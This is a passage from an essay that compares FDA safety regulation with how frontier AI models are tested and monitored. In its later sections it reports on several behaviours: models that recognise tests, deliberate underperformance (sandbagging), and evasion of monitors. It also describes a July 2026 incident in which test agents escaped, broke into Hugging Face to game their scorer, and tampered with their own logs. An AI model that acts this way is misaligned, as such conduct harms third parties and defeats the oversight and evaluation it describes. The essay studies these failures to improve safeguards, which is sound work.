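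Under the standard the FDA applied to trans fat, no developer could claim general recognition that frontier AI poses no catastrophic risk, because experts are in severe conflict about it. More limited claims might pass. Hardly any specialist would dispute that GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI at first withheld as too dangerous, is harmless by today's standards. Experts might also agree that a monitor caught 99% of the attempts in a published test, even if they disagreed about what that implied about the risk of catastrophe.

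### What developers could borrow anyway

The most useful part of the GRAS rule may be its treatment of unpublished evidence. A developer could adopt the principle that published results must be enough to support the claim, and unpublished results may only corroborate it. Some details of biological tests are too dangerous to publish, but the developer could usually publish the design, the number of participants and the score. Where it couldn't, an assessor could state whether the conclusion would hold without the missing passages. If the conclusion wouldn't hold, the developer could still be right, but it couldn't claim that qualified experts generally agree.

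Somebody other than the developer could also choose the panel. If half of a large field doubted a claim, a random panel of five would endorse it unanimously only about 3% of the time, so a unanimous verdict would be fairly good evidence that most of the field agreed. But a developer that privately convened ten such panels would have a 27% chance of getting at least one unanimous endorsement, and could publish only that one, so panels would need to be registered before they met. Neltner, quoted by HealthDay (2013), proposed that anyone whose conflicts would disqualify them from an FDA advisory committee shouldn't sit on a GRAS panel either. That rule would be harder to apply in AI, where many of the people who know most about frontier models work for, or own shares in, the companies that build them.

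FDA advisory committees also vote in public. In November 2020 the agency asked one committee whether a particular trial was good evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, on different grounds, and three of the advisers resigned. The vote wasn't binding, but anyone could see that the FDA had gone against its experts and ask why.

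An AI panel could record dissent more precisely by publishing each member's estimate. Suppose five assessors put the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the developer has promised to keep that chance below 1%. The model passes if the developer uses the median, 0.1%, but fails if it uses the average, about 2.2%, which is above the limit almost entirely because of one assessor. The developer would have to say which it would use before the panel met, and readers would want to hear from the assessor who said 10%.

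## Whether test results can be trusted

A panel of independent experts can still reach the wrong conclusion if the test results it reviews are false. The company that wants to sell a product usually pays for the tests and often runs them, so food and drug law has rules to keep the company from distorting the evidence. The American rules for animal studies came out of a scandal at a laboratory near Chicago.

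### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It did about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all those done by private laboratories, and its clients sent the results to the government as evidence of safety.

An assistant there later testified that wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Some dead animals rotted before anyone could examine them, and staff replaced others with live ones without recording it. The assistant watched a manager make up weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats. If nobody knows which rats died or when, the study can't establish a no-effect level to divide by 100.

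Clients also influenced the wording. In 1975 IBT sent the chemical company Monsanto a draft that described one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". Monsanto asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did.

The FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study in 1976. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three men of fraud, one of whom had worked for Monsanto before and after his time at IBT. According to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies.

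### What each safeguard prevents

The FDA responded with rules called good laboratory practice, in force since June 1979. A laboratory must write down its plan before an animal study starts and identify each animal. Staff must record data at once, and any correction must leave the original entry readable and give a reason. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people doing the study, inspects the work. The laboratory must archive its records, and the FDA may inspect them. University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* shows that the FDA can also disqualify a laboratory and tell the public. Under these rules, the missing weights at IBT would have appeared as visible gaps in the records.

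Inspectors can still miss fraud if they look at the wrong records. According to Chromatography Online (2025), analysts at the generic drug maker Able Laboratories falsified test data under pressure from management. FDA inspectors checked the paper records, which looked adequate, but not the electronic data behind them. A whistleblower exposed the fraud in 2005. Good laboratory practice also doesn't make a study informative, because a study with perfect records can have too few rats to detect an effect.

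Registration deals with honest studies that nobody publishes. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA knew of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive, and companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, companies left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and published only 3 in line with the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Since 2007 American law has required companies to enter most drug trials in a public register around the time they begin, and to post the results of many of them, so outsiders can see which results are missing.

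A plan agreed in advance stops a company from choosing the most flattering analysis once it has seen the data. For example, the journal article on the large Celebrex trial covered only the first six months, when patients on the drug had fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than those on older drugs. The trial ran longer, and over the whole period most of that advantage disappeared. The FDA's reviewers had the original plan and the full data, so they could see what the article left out.

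Blinding protects a result from people's expectations. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report more side effects, and doctors who know may look harder for them. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 trials in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

### Which safeguards AI testing has

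Some AI studies use blinding and advance plans, though no law requires either. Graders in several uplift trials did not know who had used a model, and Amazon fixed its criteria beforehand. AI testing has no real counterpart to trial registration, since neither California's SB 53 nor the European code requires developers to list a safety test before running it. If a developer ran six tests and described four, readers would have no register where they could look up the other two.

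AI testing has only partial counterparts to good laboratory practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated log of changes, which discloses, for instance, that a faulty setup had produced wrong health scores. The log resembles the rule about corrections, but OpenAI chooses what to include and no inspector compares the log with the original data. OpenAI also built two of its alignment tests after Astra's training had ended, so the model couldn't have been trained on them.

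Developers may also be able to edit what outside testers write. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 for the system card, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed off. Nothing suggests that Anthropic softened a finding, and METR published its own longer assessment that week. But readers of the summary can't see any edits, and an edit as small as the one Monsanto asked for can reverse a conclusion.

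In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders could repeat developers' tests and found that the most consequential claims were often the hardest to check. Researchers can usually rerun a general knowledge test because the questions are often public. When a developer reports that expert testers found no dangerous uplift, it almost never publishes the procedure or the reason for its threshold. The paper cites a 2025 index that gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers.

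Vishwarupe and colleagues would let authors publish the materials, show them to a confidential panel, or keep them secret. An author who chose secrecy could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This is a good rule because it lets developers keep a dangerous test secret but limits what they can claim from the result. But it would apply only to papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the panel would begin with at most five papers a year. Developers publish most of their safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews.

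Repeating a test would catch invented data and many honest mistakes, but not a model that behaves well each time because it recognises the test.

### Products that can recognise a test

Even if a rat knew that a toxicologist would examine its liver, it couldn't protect the liver from damage. Patients know they are in a trial, and their expectations can affect how they feel, but comparing them with a control group that has the same expectations mostly removes this effect. Food and drug law has therefore never needed a safeguard against a product that detects when it is being tested.

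Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them, so the cars passed repeatedly. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University drove one on ordinary roads with portable equipment and measured nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 35 times the legal limit.

Engineers wrote that software to cheat, but AI models have picked up a similar ability to recognise tests without anyone setting out to teach them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did best in its family.

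The scores depend on how researchers question the models. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could understate another's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Evaluators can also look for signs that a model recognises a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage at a high reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6%. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was "significant,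 and not always verbalized".

Developers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognized a test without saying so. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and had another model score the findings from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the results for it.

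### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models' ability to recognize tests would be harmless if they behaved the same way regardless. Some evidence suggests they often do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

One recent model seems different. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, findings about older models may not apply to newer ones, even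 within a few months.

Some testers have already declined to draw firm conclusions from their tests. Anthropic did not report in full how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios, so it did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. Apollo gave OpenAI its results for Astra but warned that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

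A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the conditions in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

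They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. AISI has acknowledged the opposing argument. In one set of simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, those runs are much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But after the July incident, a developer who excuses attacks on this basis should have to show that the model can tell real targets from fake ones.

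Good behaviour in a recognised test deserves less weight, just as isolated case reports can count against a medical device but not for it.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could hide what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it would undermine any claim that a model is below a capability threshold.

In December 2024 Apollo Research published a test in which models read that they would lose their arithmetic ability if they scored high in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about a third. The test shows that a model can underperform in a scenario built to give it a reason to. It doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary safety tests, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

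Methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests are weak. In December 2025 an AISI team led by Jordan Taylor described an exercise in which one group trained some models to underperform and another group couldn't reliably identify them. A little further training on correct answers restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

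OpenAI found that when Astra was told to underperform, it could evade monitors built to detect this. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful, because Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor, but they are open to the same doubt, that Astra may have recognized it was being tested.

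### Why a larger sample or safety factor doesn't help

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. What the tests show then depends on how many of them it recognises:

| Share of tests recognised | Harm rate in the tests | Factor needed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 100 |
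| 99.9% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | None is large enough |

Running more tests only makes the figure in the middle column more precise. With 10 million tests, a developer could be very confident in a rate of 0.01% that is still a hundred times too low.

A safety factor of 100 would be exactly right for the third row but ten times too small for the fourth. To choose the right factor, the developer needs to know how often the model recognises a test without saying so, and that rate may change with the next model. Toxicologists also guess at the difference between rats and people, but they don't have to allow for test subjects getting better at hiding harm from one study to the next.

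One of Apollo's results for Astra would be much weaker evidence if the model recognised nearly every run as a test. In a simulated research task, the model falsified no data in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, its falsification rate in such a task should be below about 0.015%. If the model recognised half of the runs as tests and we exclude those, 10,000 remain and the limit doubles to 0.03%. If it recognised 99.9% of them, only 20 remain, and the true rate could be as high as 14%.

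### Making tests more realistic

The most direct response is to build tests that models can't distinguish from real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had done something similar with ordinary conversations for earlier releases. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

The simulation was good but not perfect. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though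 the models may have recognized tests without saying so.

Testers can compare two models on ordinary tasks by replaying past work. Replaying is much less useful for learning how a model would act if it had an opportunity to do enormous damage, because past work contains few such opportunities or none. Testers have to invent those scenarios, and invented scenarios tend to be the ones that models recognise as tests.

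Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In AISI's July test, the model reached real people through a real internet connection, which was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time. AISI no longer enables it by default. In its later tests of Astra, other models simulated the whole network, and Astra sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation.

### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can also measure a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, and try to suppress it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it studied distinguished tests from real use internally. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including two of Anthropic's system cards, in which researchers weakened or altered the internal signal of this recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. So recognition affected at least some of the test results.

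In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that suppression can recover a model's real behaviour. They trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in normal use. After they adjusted its internal activity, the model used its normal style during tests too. The researchers could tell that this worked because they had chosen both behaviours. With a frontier model, nobody knows beforehand how it would behave in a real emergency, so a rise in misbehaviour after the adjustment could reflect the model's real tendencies or damage to its judgement. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which most outside assessors don't have.

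### Comparing tests with real use

Volkswagen was caught through measurements of its cars on the road, and the equivalent for AI is to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in use. OpenAI found that models reasoned about grading or monitoring at almost the same rate in its simulation as in real coding work, which is some evidence that the simulation is realistic. OpenAI now also monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, to look for misbehaviour that its tests missed.

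This comparison doesn't require access to the model's internals or a guess about what the model believes. It works best for common behaviour. A diesel car pollutes on every trip, so a few drives were enough to expose the difference. A model might get a chance to do catastrophic harm once in ten million conversations, and the harm itself could be the first sign that its tests had been misleading.

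## Evidence collected after release

Drug regulators expect to discover some harms only after approval, because trials are too small and too short to reveal them all. Approval is therefore provisional, and the FDA keeps collecting evidence while people take the drug.

Much of that evidence comes from adverse event reports, which describe harm that someone suspects a drug caused. Doctors and patients can voluntarily send them to the FDA. A manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction its label doesn't mention must report it within 15 days. The FDA can also require a company to run more studies after approval. If a danger looks real, the usual response is to change the label, sometimes by adding a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. A recall takes a faulty batch or a whole product off the shelves, and a withdrawal ends sales of the drug.

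Companies usually withdraw drugs themselves, partly because the FDA's procedure is slow. The agency approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that another trial confirm the benefit. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They found that 71 of the drugs (32%) were later withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or public safety alert. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so later evidence mostly changed how doctors used a drug rather than removing it from the market. Drugs that the FDA had approved close to a deadline had almost twice the rate of such events, which fits Carpenter's earlier finding about hurried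 reviews.

### Vioxx before and after approval

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller related to Celebrex, in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. The following year, a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, to see which caused less stomach bleeding. Vioxx caused less bleeding, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

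Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. But to explain the trial's result, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin, which doctors prescribe for that purpose, prevents about a third in people at high risk. The FDA and Merck negotiated over the label until April 2002, when they added the heart attack results. The FDA couldn't order a company to change a label until Congress gave it that power in 2007.

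In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial confirmed that Vioxx increased cardiovascular risk. Merck was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, and 46 patients taking it had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx that month, after some 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

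The trials before approval were accurate about what they measured, but most were short. Neither of the later trials was designed to look for heart attacks, so the discovery depended partly on Merck's decision to test the drug for other uses.

### What voluntary reports miss

Adverse event reports could hardly have exposed Vioxx's heart attack risk. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway. If the drug causes another 5,000, each looks like any other heart attack, and few doctors will think of reporting it. If the drug destroys the livers of 20 people, even a few reports will stand out, because sudden liver failure with no known cause affects only about one person in a million a year. Voluntary reports are better at revealing a rare, distinctive injury than an increase in a common one, even if the increase kills far more people.

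The reports also don't show how many people took the drug. A hundred reports might come from 10,000 users or from 10 million. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. A news story or a lawsuit can raise the number of reports without any change in the harm. And as with ephedra, a report shows only that someone suspected the product. The FDA now also searches insurance and hospital records, which let it count users and compare them with similar patients.

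An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can count every conversation and look for misuse in the records. But it usually can't see what happens afterwards. If someone asks for a program and uses it a month later to break into a hospital's computers, the developer's records may show only an ordinary programming request.

### Incident reports for AI

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's requirement to report within 72 hours has not yet taken effect. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

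The public has learned almost nothing from these reporting duties so far. California's first annual summary is due in 2027, and it will combine incidents and leave out names. According to the law's text on CounselStack, the summary must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. European developers report to the authorities, not to the public.

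Large developers must also send California, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Mission Local reports that in August the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, besides disclosing the incidents, OpenAI introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. As with voluntary drug reports, nobody can calculate an incident rate from these disclosures, and a company that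 discloses more incidents may simply be looking harder for them.

### The escape of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The escaped models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026) placed the model below the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) reported that Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It also disclosed that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, though they rarely did.

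When OpenAI published the system card, the attack had already begun. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the break-in begins |
| July 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| July 9 | OpenAI publishes the system card |
| July 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
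| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent broke into its systems |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The victim therefore noticed the attack and told the public before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is consistent with the table but could lead readers to think that OpenAI noticed first.

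It is hard to say whether the incident disproved the system card. The prototype led the attack, and the models could use far more computing per task than customers can buy. The card also didn't define "hardened", so OpenAI could say that Hugging Face's systems didn't qualify. OpenAI continued to say that Sol had been assessed at High, but it had also written in July that the incident implied that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A claim that listed the targets tested and the computing allowed would have been easier to check against the incident.

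OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full hacking ability. Based on later tests, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, its claims about the public product may have been true. But its claim that the test environment was "highly isolated" failed, because the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with programming packages.

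OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. Forlini reports that they found 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages on a message board the agents had improvised from a file-sharing system. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The outside study also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. By the time of the break-in, the models could already produce an answer to any of the tasks without solving it properly. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. Hiding the test answers better would not have removed that motive. The models also tampered with records of their own actions.

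The study had limits that a drug inspector would not accept. According to Mission Local, it covered only June 26 to July 13, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. So they could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted on the warning signs in May, or explain why it did not discover what its models had done until a week after July 13.

### Why the law didn't require a report

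A California official told lawmakers on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident.

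When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of tampering came out on August 26, more than two weeks after the official spoke. That evidence makes the deception part of the test much easier to meet, though the increase in catastrophic risk is still open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires developers to establish certain facts before they report, even though a report is supposed to help uncover those facts. A drug company, by contrast, must report a serious unexpected reaction even if it doubts that its drug was the cause.

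They propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or show that safeguards failed, even if nobody was hurt. Companies could send a short notice first and the details after the emergency. Broader duties would cost more and produce more false alarms, so they suggest letting companies combine and anonymise less serious reports. They also warn that a duty triggered by a risk assessment can encourage a company to skip the assessment, unless the law sets a minimum standard for it.

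A wider definition wouldn't necessarily have made OpenAI disclose sooner. The 15 days run from discovery, so a duty triggered on July 20 would have let OpenAI wait until August 4. The longer delay came from weak monitoring, which a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't penalise.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called on the state to strengthen SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack.

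OpenAI also changed how it monitors models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

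### Which harms later evidence can correct

Evidence collected after release works best when a harm is frequent, visible and reversible. The flattery in one version of GPT-4o met all three conditions, because users encountered it every day and could see it, and OpenAI could restore the old version. The July break-in was visible because Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems, and largely reversible because Hugging Face could contain the intrusion and OpenAI could deactivate the prototype.

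Some people are always harmed before this evidence exists. Suppose a regulator needs ten reports before it will act on a fatal drug reaction, and doctors report 6% of cases. About 167 people will die before the tenth report arrives. Those deaths are terrible, but withdrawing the drug could still save thousands of people. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, that one case is enough to alert everyone, but the million are already dead. Faster reporting could only help contain the epidemic or prevent a second one.

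Reports of near misses are more useful here. The July incident killed nobody, but it showed that models could escape a test and attack a third party. OpenAI tightened its controls as a result. A near miss helps only if someone recognises it, however, and Forlini quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Some disasters may also come without a near miss, for instance if the first person to misuse a model for a biological weapon works in secret and succeeds.

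### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, faster than a drug recall, but once it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

In 1937 FDA inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide that Massengill had made. All the deaths came from the remaining six gallons, so each gallon recovered probably saved lives. Recovering the same share of an AI model's copies would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with a remaining copy can make more. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

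Publishing a model's weights also weakens the evidence that might justify a recall. The developer can't count the users, read their conversations or make them install a safer version. It has even less information than the FDA gets from voluntary reports, because nobody has to tell the developer about a serious incident.

Open models have safety benefits too. Hugging Face used open models to reconstruct the July attack, and a defender who holds a copy doesn't need another company's permission to use it. That is a reason to publish some models, but a developer can't recall weights once they are published. It therefore needs better evidence before publishing them than before offering the same model on its own servers, where it can correct a mistake.

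### Staged release

The nearest AI equivalent to phased drug trials is to give a model to a few people and then to progressively larger groups. The first phase of a drug's human trials usually tests doses and common side effects in 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. The second tests the drug in up to a few hundred patients, and the third in several hundred to about 3,000.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. On June 26, at the US government's request, it gave the models to a small group of trusted partners. It published the system card for the wider launch 13 days later. According to OpenAI, the preview was partly meant to test whether the safeguards limited misuse while still letting legitimate users do their work. OpenAI opposed making this kind of government process permanent because it keeps useful tools from the public and from people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI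 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company planned to restrict access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools.

The preview could not have prevented the July break-in, which grew out of tests inside OpenAI that had started before the partners had access. A staged release therefore has to begin inside the company. It might look like this:

| Stage | Users | What to measure before the next stage |
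|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | The developer's testers | How often the model tries to leave the test network, and how quickly monitors notice |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, with every run monitored |
| Limited preview | Vetted partners | The share of simulated attacks that safeguards stop, and of legitimate requests they wrongly block |
| General access | The public, through the developer's servers | Confirmed misuse per million conversations, and the time needed to fix each new way around the safeguards |
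| Published weights | Anyone | What the model can do after hostile users remove its safeguards and retrain it (measured before publication) |

The July models would have failed the first stage on both counts.

Vetted partners are a poor guide to how people will misuse a model, much as healthy volunteers are a poor guide to how a drug will affect the sick. Later drug trials correct this by recruiting patients, but AI developers cannot knowingly recruit terrorists. Paid testers can imitate them during the preview, but real attackers first appear when the public gets access, so developers should also expand public access in steps.

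Each stage also needs a limit, set before the stage begins, that would stop the release. OpenAI's announcement of the preview gave none. Suppose a developer decides to halt if safeguards miss more than 1% of simulated attacks, and the partners' testers get through in 3 of 100 attempts. The estimated miss rate is three times the limit, but a model with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would do at least this badly about 8% of the time. As with an uplift trial, the developer must decide beforehand what to do if the result is unclear.

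The length of a stage matters as well as its size. A 13-day preview can show that safeguards block too many ordinary requests, because users will complain at once. It is much less likely to reveal a break-in that the victim doesn't discover for a month.
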